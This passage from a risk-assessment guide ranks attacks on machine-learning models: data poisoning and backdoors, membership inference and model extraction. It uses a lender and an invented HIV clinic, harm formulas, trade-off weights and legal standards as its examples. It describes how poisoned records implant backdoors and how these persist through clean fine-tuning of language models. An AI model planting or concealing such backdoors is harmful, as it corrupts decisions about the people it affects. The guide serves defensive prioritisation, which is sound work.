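Further training on clean data is cheaper, but it may not fully remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models without poison for at least 1,700 steps, a little over 1 per cent of a full training run. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. One backdoor weakened quickly at first, but after 3,000 steps it was stronger than another that had started to weaken later. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't assume that its own training will remove any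 backdoor already in it.

### Why a late discovery costs so much

A leaked record does some of its harm at once, but a poisoned model goes on making bad decisions until somebody stops it. A simple estimate is

harm = monthly loss × months until the owner fixes the model + cost of the repair

Suppose the degraded loan model makes about 42 extra wrong decisions a month, each costing $1,000. The lender notices after one month and takes another month to fix it. A backdoor in the same model lets through two fraudulent loans a month, each costing $15,000, and the lender takes 18 months to notice.

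| | Degraded model | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss | $42,000 | $30,000 |
| Months until fixed | 2 | 19 |
| Cost of repair | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total harm | $104,000 | $590,000 |

The backdoor does less damage each month but more than five times as much in total. The formula can also be used to check a guessed harm figure. This backdoor would have to run for five and a half years to cause the $2 million of harm in the lender's original estimate. A team that keeps that estimate should be able to explain why it expects faster losses or such a long delay.

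Finding attacks sooner can be worth more than trying to prevent them all. If the lender reviewed its defaults every few months and found the made-up employer after six months instead of 18, the harm would fall to $230,000. A scanner that catches half of such backdoors before deployment would halve the expected harm. Rerunning it each month would add little, because it would probably miss the same backdoors again.

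Some harm from poisoning never shows up in a review. A fraudulent loan eventually defaults, but the lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so poisoning that causes wrong refusals could last much longer than poisoning that causes wrong approvals. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, also warns that people can mistake the effects of a poisoned model for an attack on the running system. Staff might then spend months blocking suspicious users while the poisoned model stays in service.

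The monthly loss also depends on the attacker. A fraudster who submits 50 false applications in a week will take more money at first but is likely to get caught, while one who submits two a month may go on for years. The lender should therefore pair each rate of loss with the delay expected at that rate. Combining the first fraudster's losses with the second's 18-month delay would describe an attack that is unlikely to go undetected for that long.

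## Comparing privacy harm with integrity harm

In the lender's original figures, a poisoning attack does $2 million of harm and a membership inference attack does $100,000. The ranking depends on this 20-to-1 ratio, which nobody has defended. If the lender put the harm from membership inference at $250,000, the expected loss from that attack would rise from $10,000 to $25,000, above the $20,000 for poisoning.

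Privacy harm, which comes from membership inference and training-data extraction, is hard to compare with integrity harm, which comes mostly from poisoning. Harm from model extraction is easier to measure because most of it is a financial loss to the model's owner.

### Different victims, different losses

Leaked records harm a lender's past customers, while a poisoned model harms new applicants by refusing them loans. Someone who faced both risks could say which was worse. When the risks fall on different people, the lender decides how much risk one group bears to reduce the other's.

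The number of victims differs too. An attacker who extracts a chatbot's training data might expose 10,000 customers slightly, while a targeted poisoning attack might ruin one business. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) argues that many privacy harms are small for each person but large in total, and that courts overlook them because they look at one victim at a time. It notes that the US Federal Trade Commission accepts that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. But adding up the harms doesn't answer someone who thinks that no number of minor embarrassments equals one bankruptcy, since that person disputes whether the harms should be added up.

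People often say that an exposure is permanent while a corrupted model can be replaced. The lender can indeed retrain its model, but it can't make a stranger forget a diagnosis. Citron and Solove quote the Supreme Court of Illinois making a similar point about the state's biometric privacy law, which is meant to make companies prevent problems before they "cannot be undone". But replacing the model repairs the lender's system, not the lives of the people it turned down. What matters for the harm figure is how much the victims can recover:

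| Event | When it injures somebody | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked account number | Later, if a thief uses it | A new account number |
| Leaked diagnosis | At once, through distress; later, if an employer finds out | Very little |
| Wrongly refused loan | At once | A new offer, if the lender finds the mistake in time |
| Backdoor that nobody has triggered | Not yet | Retraining without the poisoned records |

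The table also shows that a leaked diagnosis can hurt someone immediately, while a backdoor may sit unused for years. The usual contrast, which treats privacy loss as a risk of later injury and a wrong decision as an immediate injury, is therefore only roughly right.

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. A team can use the same list for the wrong decisions that integrity attacks cause. A wrongly refused loan, for example, does economic harm and may also be discriminatory. Using one list for both kinds of attack makes the team less likely to count distress for one set of victims and forget it for the other. The list won't catch every harm. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) reports that people experience privacy harms very differently from how legal categories describe them.

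### Whether a risk of injury is already a harm

When a stranger learns that a customer once defaulted, the consequences depend on what the stranger does next. In an example from Citron and Solove, a company that improperly receives personal data from another might misuse it next week, misuse it after the deadline for suing has passed, or never use it. They argue that courts should recognise more of these risks as harm. They also argue that in many cases courts shouldn't require proof of harm, because the lawsuit is meant to deter future offenders.

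The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of security threats. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but no business had seen it. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the court held 5–4 that people could seek damages in federal court only if the violation had concretely harmed them. Only the 1,853 could therefore sue for damages over their reports.

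The majority's rule has a good case behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* explains that, according to Justice Kavanaugh, keeping information without disclosing it had not traditionally been grounds for a lawsuit. A rule that counted every possible future injury would have no obvious limit, since almost any error in a file could hurt somebody one day. In an earlier case, the court gave the example of a wrong postcode, and it is hard to imagine that error harming anyone by itself. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* reports that the majority also thought letting unharmed people enforce federal law would breach the separation of powers.

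Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, replied that TransUnion had violated a duty it owed to each person, and that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proving any damage. Citron and Solove add that the "tradition" keeps changing, so judges can draw different answers from it.

The lender doesn't have to choose a side, because the court was deciding who should get money after the event, while a security team is deciding what to prevent. The majority was more generous on prevention. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* explains that a risk of future harm may be enough to seek an injunction, which is an order to stop, even though it isn't enough for damages. The lender would therefore misapply the case if it entered zero for every exposure that hasn't yet led to fraud.

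The majority's argument does rule out the opposite mistake, which is to treat every exposure as though the worst had already happened. The harm from one exposure is

harm per exposure = immediate harm + (chance of later injury × size of that injury)

Suppose a leaked loan record leads to fraud 3 per cent of the time, at a cost of $2,000, and the lender values the immediate distress at $40. The harm is then $40 + 0.03 × $2,000 = $100. The 3 per cent is separate from the likelihood of the attack because it applies only after the attack has succeeded. The lender can also use the $100 figure to check its earlier estimate of $100,000 of harm, which would require exposing 1,000 customers. The attacker in that estimate therefore can't be a neighbour who looks up one person.

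### Privacy as a right

Some people reject any attempt to weigh privacy harm against integrity harm. Suppose a clerk reads a customer's medical file out of curiosity, tells nobody and never thinks of it again. The customer is no worse off, yet most people would say the clerk wronged them. If so, privacy matters apart from its effect on welfare, and a benefit to other people can't make up for its loss. A bank that owes a customer $500 must pay it even if somebody else would benefit more from the money. On this view, the lender owes each customer confidentiality in the same way, and shouldn't weigh that duty against loans to strangers.

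This argument is persuasive when an organisation is considering exposing people for its own purposes. It is less persuasive for a defence budget, because the lender is deciding how much to spend on stopping attackers who would hurt one group or the other, and isn't planning to expose anyone itself. The applicants can also claim a right to be judged on their own records rather than a saboteur's. If both groups have rights, an appeal to rights doesn't settle who gets protected first. If the duty to prevent leaks had no limit, the lender could never spend anything on defending against poisoning, because some chance of a leak always remains.

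European regulators treat data protection as a fundamental right but still allow some balancing. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, describes one such test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data must have a lawful and real purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights and interests don't override its own.

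The objection still supports setting a minimum level of protection. The lender could decide that no customer should face more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure in a year, pay for that first, and then rank the remaining risks by expected harm. This would protect the few people whose records are unusually easy to identify, who might be overlooked in a ranking by total harm.

### Scores from 1 to 5

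Many risk registers rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Suppose the lender gives membership inference a likelihood of 4 and a harm of 2, and gives poisoning a likelihood of 2 and a harm of 5. Poisoning comes first. Then a colleague points out that the lowest step in harm is a big one and the higher steps are small, and relabels the five harm levels 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5:

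| Labels for the harm levels | Membership inference | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The ranking of the two attacks has reversed, although no one's judgment of either attack has changed. Both sets of labels put the five levels in the same order, which is all the scale was meant to record, but multiplying harm by likelihood also uses the ratios between labels. Membership inference has twice the likelihood score, so poisoning ranks higher only if its harm label is more than twice as large. A harm label of 5 meets that condition against a 2, which it exceeds by a factor of 2.5, but not against a 3, where the factor is only 1.67.

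If one attack scores at least as high as another on both harm and likelihood, changing the numbers on the scales without changing their order can't reverse the ranking. A table of scores can therefore rank extracting customers' emails above extracting public web pages, if the two are equally likely. It can't reliably rank two attacks when one is more likely and the other more harmful, as with membership inference and poisoning.

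Rounding causes a second problem. Suppose the lender sorts its own figures into bands:

- Likelihood is 1 up to 1 per cent, 2 up to 5, 3 up to 10, 4 up to 25, and 5 above that.
- Harm is 1 up to $10,000, 2 up to $100,000, 3 up to $1 million, 4 up to $10 million, and 5 above that.

Membership inference, with a likelihood of 10 per cent and a harm of $100,000, scores 3 × 2 = 6. Poisoning, at 1 per cent and $2 million, scores 1 × 4 = 4. Membership inference ranks first by score, although poisoning has twice the expected loss.

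Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically. He noted that organisations used them for risks ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions. He also warned that they can rate the smaller of two risks higher, especially when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this "risk inversion" and illustrates it with Cox's example of a fuel leak.

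A group can agree on a score of "4" in a minute, but may make up numbers if asked for exact percentages. A team that prefers scores can keep them by giving each step a fixed meaning. If each step on both scales means ten times more than the last, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them. Membership inference then gets 4 + 2 = 6 and poisoning gets 2 + 5 = 7, and the one-point difference means that poisoning has ten times the expected loss.

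However good the arithmetic, somebody has to decide which leaks and which loan refusals both count as "5", and that decision is the comparison the team was trying to make. FIRST made it for every user of CVSS by weighting confidentiality and integrity losses equally.

### Prices

Measuring harm in money is useful because the lender's budget is already in dollars. A lender that refuses to spend $50,000 to prevent 1,000 exposures is implicitly valuing each one at less than $50, but the right price is hard to find.

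One way is to look at what people will give up for privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, ran an experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. In return for filling in a survey, each got a real gift card. In the four main groups, the choice was between a $10 card that was anonymous and a $12 card that linked her name to her purchases. The groups differed only in how the researchers presented the choice:

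| How the choice began | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| She had the $10 anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| She had neither card, and read about the anonymous one first | 42.2% |
| She had neither card, and read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| She had the $12 card and could swap it | 9.7% |

A fifth group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 card with their names attached. The anonymous card was chosen by 95.7 per cent, so the shoppers evidently understood the question.

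Shoppers who started with privacy were five times as likely to end up with it as those who would have had to pay $2 for it. Standard economic theory would predict the same share in every row, because every shopper had the same two cards to choose from. To estimate a rough price, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the anonymous card valued privacy at $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. The average was then about $1.04 among people asked to sell their privacy and $0.19 among those asked to buy it. The ratio between the two is 5.47, compared with an average of 2.92 in studies of ordinary goods.

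The best-supported explanation for such gaps is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. A shopper holding the anonymous card sees the swap as a loss of privacy, while one holding the $12 card sees it as a loss of $2. People can use market prices to judge what ordinary goods are worth, but few ever buy or sell privacy on its own. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to the researchers. People may ask a high price to show that their dignity isn't for sale, and refuse to pay because they think they were already entitled to privacy.

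The experiment concerned small sums, ordinary purchases and disclosure to researchers, so $1.04 is not a suitable price for a leaked loan record. The ratio between the two prices is more worrying than either price. If the lender surveyed 10,000 customers and got the same answers, it would value their privacy at $10,400 or $1,900, depending on how it asked the question. An integrity harm of $5,000 would rank below the first figure and above the second.

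Customers give the lender their records on the understanding that it will keep them private, and an attacker takes that privacy away, so the selling price seems closer to what customers lose. There is also an argument for the buying price, since customers ultimately pay for the lender's defences through their interest rates. Neither price is very reliable. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* describes an experiment in which people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave their data away for small bonuses if they could avoid seeing the consequences.

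Shoppers' choices may also reflect how little they know about the danger. When Acquisti and colleagues asked the women why they chose as they did, only one of those who took the anonymous card mentioned safety. The others said they didn't want anyone to link or track them. A price from such an experiment may reflect people's dislike of being watched and leave out most of the later risk of fraud.

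### Weights from experts

Bitton and colleagues took their weights from security experts. That makes sense for questions such as which kind of access is hardest to get, since the experts have tried to get it. But they don't have the same authority on whether a leaked diagnosis is worse than a refused mortgage. A doctor, a debt adviser or someone who has been through either would know more. The lender could ask a small panel of past borrowers and new applicants, who between them would bear both harms.

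Whether privacy matters more than integrity depends on how many records leak and how many decisions go wrong, so the question has no answer unless it specifies amounts. For example, people can at least disagree clearly about how many leaked loan records would be as bad as one wrongly refused loan.

The average of their answers depends on which way round the lender asks the question. Suppose three people say that one refused loan is as bad as 10, 50 and 1,000 leaked records. The average is 353 records. If the lender instead asks how many refused loans are as bad as one leaked record, consistent answers would be 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001. These average 0.040, or only 25 records per loan, so the first average is 14 times the second. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three answers and takes the cube root, gives 79 records either way, and the median gives 50. Since each of these methods could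 put a different attack first, the lender should publish the individual answers along with any average.

### Separate rankings

The lender could also keep separate lists for privacy and integrity, and never compare items across them. This is the most honest choice if the people involved can't agree on a common scale. It also prevents a large, uncertain estimate for one kind of harm from outweighing everything on the other list. Two lists are enough if each kind of harm has its own budget, or if one defence helps with both. For example, limiting how many records each customer can contribute to a training set makes poisoning harder and can also reduce how much the model reveals about that customer.

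Two lists don't help when there is money for only one more defence and each list has a candidate. Suppose $50,000 would prevent either 400 exposures or five wrong refusals. A manager who chooses to prevent the refusals has treated one refusal as at least as bad as 80 exposures. Splitting the budget equally between the lists still involves a judgement about the two harms, because a different split would protect one group more, but nobody else can see that judgement.

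### The trade-off weight

The last method makes that judgement visible without requiring anyone to state an exact price. The trade-off weight, w, is the number of privacy exposures that somebody judges to be as bad as one wrong decision caused by a corrupted model. A privacy attack ranks above a poisoning attack if

expected exposures > w × expected wrong decisions

The order therefore flips when w equals the expected exposures divided by the expected wrong decisions. If the lender expects 200 exposures a year from the privacy attack and four wrong decisions a year from poisoning, the order flips at w = 50. Someone who sets w at 100 and someone who sets it at 1,000 would both deal with poisoning first. Their disagreement would affect the order only if one of them set w below 50.

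The weight w also varies widely with people's views on privacy. Someone who thinks no benefit to applicants could justify even one exposure would set w to zero and always put privacy first, while someone who counts only exposures that have already led to a concrete injury would set it very high. Most people fall somewhere in between, and a team can ask whether its own w is above or below 50.

The flip point requires the team to judge only whether w is above or below a threshold, whereas a price would commit it to one number. Readers who reject the team's judgement can substitute their own and see whether the order changes. Critics could still call this a form of pricing, and they would be partly right, since anyone who also puts a price on a wrong decision has put one on an exposure.

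The weight is meaningful only if the team defines what counts as an exposure and a wrong decision. An exposure could be a stranger learning that a named person defaulted, and a wrong decision could be the lender refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. A leaked diagnosis or a missed cancer would need a different weight. The formula also treats every exposure as equally bad, which may be wrong if the first leak has already destroyed customers' trust. It leaves out model extraction, which the lender has to compare in money.

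### What EU law requires

European Union legislators have set duties to protect both privacy and integrity, but they have not specified how a team should weigh harm to one against harm to the other.

The main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about identifiable people. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on such information still counts as personal data. The EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. If a company can show that running its model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it.

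Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. That includes what other information an attacker might have, what it would cost to get, and how the technology is developing. They should also consider unintended third parties who get hold of the model, so they can't rule out an attack just because the weights are on a private server. The Board gives membership inference as an example of an attack that may be possible in realistic scenarios.

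The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so the test depends on the person at greatest risk, not on the average. Suppose a model has 10,000 people in its training data, and an attacker can almost certainly identify ten of them but learns nothing about the others. The average risk is one in a thousand, but the risk to those ten is high. A lender that reports only an attack's average accuracy therefore hasn't shown that it meets the Board's standard. However, the Board sets no percentage for "insignificant" and doesn't consider how many wrong decisions would equal the harm of one exposure.

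Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their security measures must, where appropriate, address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also covers attacks on confidentiality, so it doesn't rank integrity above privacy. The lender's model counts as high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness.

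Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules, and notes that some systems already on the market get a grace period.

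Until December 2027, the lender faces GDPR penalties for a leak but has no duty under Article 15 of the AI Act to prevent poisoning. If it ranked attacks by legal exposure alone, poisoning could move up the list after that date, even though the harm to applicants would be the same.

### Why a fine is the wrong measure of harm

A fine is a definite amount of money, but it is a poor measure of harm because the maximum can depend on the company's size. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If two lenders with turnovers of €50 million and €5 billion leak the same 1,000 records, the first could be fined up to €20 million and the second up to €200 million, even though the customers are equally badly off.

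The amounts differ because a fine is meant to deter rather than compensate. Citron and Solove distinguish compensation, which should match the victim's loss, from deterrence, which requires a sum large enough to change the offender's behaviour. Under the US law on unwanted telemarketing, for example, a person can claim $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. An unwanted call does less than $500 of damage to the recipient, but Congress set the sum high enough to make suing worthwhile because regulators couldn't pursue most complaints.

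A company's liability can also be large when each person's loss is small. Citron and Solove point out that a few cents of compensation for each of a billion people would do little for any of them but could bankrupt a company. But an attack that nobody discovers brings no fine, and membership inference leaves so little trace that the expected fine may be close to zero even when the victims lose a great deal.

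The lender should record fines on a separate line for its own losses, multiplied by the chance that a regulator finds out. If its ranking covers everybody's losses, it should leave fines out of the total, because a fine moves money from the lender to the state without changing what happened to the victims. Similarly, if the lender pays a customer $100 in compensation for a $100 loss, the loss moves from the customer to the lender and the total harm is still $100.

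## Working out a ranking from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, an HIV clinic uses a model to predict which patients will drop out of treatment, so that staff can call them first. The clinic retrains the model on patient records uploaded by partner clinics. Outsiders can query the model and see a confidence score with each prediction.

Health researchers have built models for this purpose. *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up* (Wu, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 115,822 HIV patients at 167 health facilities in Haiti. *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care* (Maskew, Parrott and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing model to data from two South African trials. But every input for the invented clinic, from the number of attacks to the value of a copied model, is illustrative, and a real clinic would have to replace them all.

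The clinic considers two kinds of attacker, an outsider who can only query the model and a partner who can also add training records. It leaves training-data extraction out of the ranking because a prediction and a score reveal almost nothing about what is in anyone's record.

### Membership inference

Everyone in the training data has HIV, so an attacker who confirms that somebody is in it learns that person's diagnosis. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are patients. The attack has a true-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

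- Patients exposed: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- People wrongly named as patients: 900 × 0.001 = 0.9

The attacker can therefore be about 92 per cent sure of each name on the list. If outsiders attempt this 0.10 times a year (once in ten years) and partners 0.02 times, the expected number of exposures is

(0.10 + 0.02) × 10 = 1.2 a year

This calculation assumes that the attacker has a suitable record for each of the 1,000 people, which may be unrealistic. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest predictors in the Haitian model included how often patients had visited, had their virus levels tested and collected their HIV drugs. An attacker who already has a person's HIV prescription records doesn't need a membership test. The calculation therefore assumes that the invented clinic's model uses facts that an outsider could know about anybody, such as age, district and occupation. A real clinic whose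 model depends on drug collections should enter a much lower success rate for outsiders.

### Poisoning and model extraction

Only partners can poison the model. One of them might want the shared outreach staff to spend more time on its own patients, so it uploads false records in which patients from other districts never drop out. Suppose partners try this 0.02 times a year and succeed half the time. A successful attack makes the model miss ten patients a month for the four months it takes the clinic to notice and fix the problem. The expected number of missed patients is

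0.02 × 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 0.4 a year

The Haitian figures help to test whether ten a month is plausible. In Haiti, 7.7 per cent of patients had dropped out of care by the first check, at three months. If the invented clinic and its partners treat 3,000 patients and lose them at the same rate, about 77 drop out each month. The attack would hide about one in eight of these, which staff could easily overlook for a while.

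Model extraction costs the clinic money. It hopes to license the model to other health services, and a copy would cost it €200,000 in lost fees. With 0.05 attempts a year and a 50 per cent success rate, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.5 × €200,000 = €5,000 a year

### Putting the three in order

The clinic expects three times as many exposures as missed patients (1.2 ÷ 0.4). Poisoning therefore ranks above membership inference only if the clinic considers a missed patient more than three times as bad as an exposure, so three is the flip point for the trade-off weight.

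To choose its own weight, the clinic has to define both harms. An exposure is a stranger learning that a named person has HIV. A missed patient is someone who was going to drop out of treatment and didn't get a call. Some of these patients would have dropped out even after a call, so missing one is less bad than causing someone to stop treatment. Suppose a panel of patients judges stopping treatment to be as bad as 20 exposures, and a call prevents it one time in four. A missed patient then counts as 20 × 0.25 = 5 exposures, and poisoning ranks first.

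Comparing either attack with model extraction requires a price. Extraction outranks membership inference only if the clinic values an exposure at less than €5,000 ÷ 1.2, or about €4,200. If the clinic chooses €10,000, a missed patient is worth five times that, and the ranking is:

| Attack | Expected each year | Value of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 0.4 missed patients | €50,000 | €20,000 |
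| Membership inference | 1.2 exposures | €10,000 | €12,000 |
| Model extraction | 0.025 copies | €200,000 | €5,000 |

The table leaves out the people wrongly named as patients. Some could lose a job or a relationship over a diagnosis they don't have. If the clinic counts each of them as an exposure, the total rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and the flip point from 3 to 3.3, but the order stays the same.

### Changing the inputs

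Each row below changes one of the clinic's inputs and keeps the others the same. The last column uses the clinic's own weight of 5 and its price of €10,000 for an exposure.

| Change | Exposures a year | Missed patients a year | Flip point | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | Poisoning, membership inference, extraction |
| The clinic notices and fixes poisoning within a month | 1.2 | 0.1 | 12 | Membership inference, then a tie |
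| The weights leak, and outsiders' attempts rise to 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 8 | Membership inference, poisoning |
| The model returns only labels, and the true-positive rate falls to 2% | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Poisoning, extraction, membership inference |
| Partners can no longer upload records | 1.2 | 0 | None | Membership inference, extraction |

If the clinic waited to see who dropped out, it would struggle to fix the model within a month. Wu and colleagues counted patients as lost only if they were still absent 28 days after they were due to collect their drugs. The clinic would do better to test each new version of the model on a fixed set of old, trusted records before using it. This would show whether a new version suddenly missed patients from some districts.

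If the weights leak, model extraction drops out of the ranking because there is no secret left to protect.

The label-only row depends on how good the attacker's method is. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that attacks using only labels did about as well on average as attacks using confidence scores. On data other than images, they came within four percentage points but took 10,000 queries. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) found that label-only attacks did badly when very few false positives were allowed, which supports a large cut in the true-positive rate.

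However, Peng and colleagues also introduced a stronger attack that needs only one query per record. The attacker trains stand-in models and uses them to alter a picture just enough that a model not trained on it should misclassify it. If the target still classifies it correctly, the attacker concludes that the picture was in its training data. On one set of pictures, 96.2 per cent of those the attack identified as members were members, compared with 71.4 per cent for the best earlier label-only attack. If half the pictures tested were members, the equivalent figure at the clinic, where only one person in ten is a patient, would be about 74 per cent. The attack may work less well on patient records, which are harder to alter gradually than pictures, but the clinic should still test it before entering 2 per cent.

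Ending partner uploads removes the risk of poisoning by a partner, but the model may get worse without those records. If it misses even one extra patient a year as a result, the defence does more harm than the attack, which was expected to cause 0.4 missed patients a year.

If the clinic both returns only labels and fixes poisoning within a month, the flip point is 2.4, close to where it started, but the expected loss from the two attacks falls from €32,000 to €7,400. The flip point only helps decide which attack to deal with first, so the clinic should also track the total expected loss.

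Partners might also combine poisoning with membership inference. In the *Truth Serum* experiments, planting copies of a target picture raised the true-positive rate of membership inference from 7 to 59 per cent. If partners could reach that rate at the clinic, expected exposures would rise to 0.10 × 10 + 0.02 × 59 = 2.2 a year, and the flip point would rise to about 5.5. Membership inference would then rank just above poisoning, even though partners would make no more attempts than before.

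### Which input to measure first

A sensitivity test moves one input at a time across its plausible range to see how far the answer moves. For the clinic, the ranges might be:

| Input | Range | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.8% to 10% | 0.24 to 3 |
| Months until poisoning is fixed | 1 to 12 | 12 to 1 |
| Partners' poisoning attempts a year | 0.005 to 0.05 | 12 to 1.2 |
| Outsiders' membership inference attempts a year | 0.02 to 0.30 | 1 to 8 |
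| Success rate of poisoning | 20% to 80% | 7.5 to 1.9 |

The clinic should measure the true-positive rate first. It moves the flip point by a factor of 12.5, slightly more than any other input in the table, and the clinic can measure it on its own model. The attempt rates matter almost as much, but no experiment can measure how often a partner will cheat.

The starting figure of 10 per cent is close to what Jebreel and Sánchez found for an image classifier trained as in the original LiRA experiments. Their results for all three training methods, with thresholds set from the reference models, would give the clinic these flip points:

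| Training method | True-positive rate | Attacker's average confidence with a prior of 10% | Clinic's flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 92% | 3 |
| Measures against overfitting | 2.8% | 73% | 0.8 |
| Those measures and a pre-trained model | 0.6% | 37% | 0.2 |

The clinic can't assume its own rate is at the low end. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise a lot. An average can also hide the patients at greatest risk. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tested models on maternal health records. For two models without privacy protection, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the most exposed records had been used.

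*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its membership inference risk, and concluded that the absolute risk has to be assessed after training. This is relevant here because all four methods Wu and colleagues compared were based on decision trees.

Training the reference models took Jebreel and Sánchez about 29 hours, and training them for a small model of patient records should take less. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) looks for a way to avoid training them. The clinic could start with the quick check of error ratios, but it is only a rough guide. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, a model of shopping records had a lower ratio than an image classifier (1.7 against 1.9), yet the attack found more of its members.

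If the clinic wants to know which patients need protection, it should run the attack several times and rank the records by risk, because the ranking changes between runs. When Jebreel and Sánchez listed the 500 riskiest of 50,000 pictures in each of 12 runs, two runs shared 330 pictures on average, and only 134 pictures appeared in all 12.

With the clinic's weight of 5, membership inference would rank first if the measured rate were above about 17 per cent, and last, behind model extraction, if it were below about 4 per cent. Between those figures, the original order would not change.

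The clinic should next measure how long it takes to fix a poisoned model, because a time below 2.4 months would also put membership inference first. It can find out by adding false records to a copy of its training data, training a test model on the copy, and seeing which of its usual checks detect the problem. Staff should not use the test model for real patients.

### Microsoft's ratings for the same clinic

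Microsoft's classification gives a different order. The table applies it to the clinic, treating the patients' records and the model's weights as confidential and using the 2023 rating for poisoning:

| Attack | Microsoft's rating | Harm if the attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Critical | €2,000,000 | €20,000 |
| Model extraction | Critical | €200,000 | €5,000 |
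| Membership inference | Moderate | €100,000 | €12,000 |

Microsoft's ratings fit the harm column, apart from the tie at the top. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft described the classification as a way for outside researchers and its own engineers to discuss the impact of reported flaws. Once someone reports a flaw, Microsoft has to decide how urgently to fix it. The clinic is deciding what to defend against over the next year, so it also has to estimate how often people will attack. It expects 0.12 membership inference attacks a year but only 0.025 successful copies, which is why those two attacks change places in the ranking.

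The harm column also depends on the euro values the clinic assigns. If it valued an exposure at more than €20,000, membership inference would rank above model extraction on harm alone.

Microsoft's Moderate rating for membership inference seems too low for this clinic. For confidential data, Microsoft rates attribute inference one step higher, as Important. In that attack, someone who knows part of a training record works out a sensitive detail. At an HIV clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis, so the harm to the patient is much the same from either attack. Microsoft's rating also stays the same whether an attack exposes one patient or 10,000.

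Red Hat, which sells business software, has a scale that gives almost the opposite result. It rates flaws that allow poisoning through fine-tuning as Low, and flaws that let attackers steal other users' data from a model as Moderate. The clinic retrains its model on partners' records, which isn't quite the same as fine-tuning, but a team that used Red Hat's labels would probably put poisoning last, while one that used Microsoft's would put it joint first.

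### Common errors

The most damaging error is leaving the attacker out of the ranking. If the clinic had considered only outsiders, it would have rated the risk of poisoning as zero. Shapira and colleagues' ranking for the online shop assumes an attacker who poses as a buyer and submits reviews, so the shop would need another ranking for a dishonest employee.

Some rankings treat laboratory success rates as likelihoods. FRAME does this in part, because its likelihood leaves out how often anyone attempts the attack. If the clinic also left this out, it would compare 10 exposures with 0.5 × 40 = 20 missed patients, and the flip point would fall from 3 to 0.5. The success rate may also depend on the attacker being unusually well equipped. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a finding that LiRA does little better than guessing when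 the attacker can train only two reference models.

Teams can also count limited access twice. The clinic expects few poisoning attempts partly because only partners can upload records. If somebody then multiplied the result by 0.1 because access is hard to get, the expected number of missed patients would fall to 0.04 and the flip point would rise to 30.

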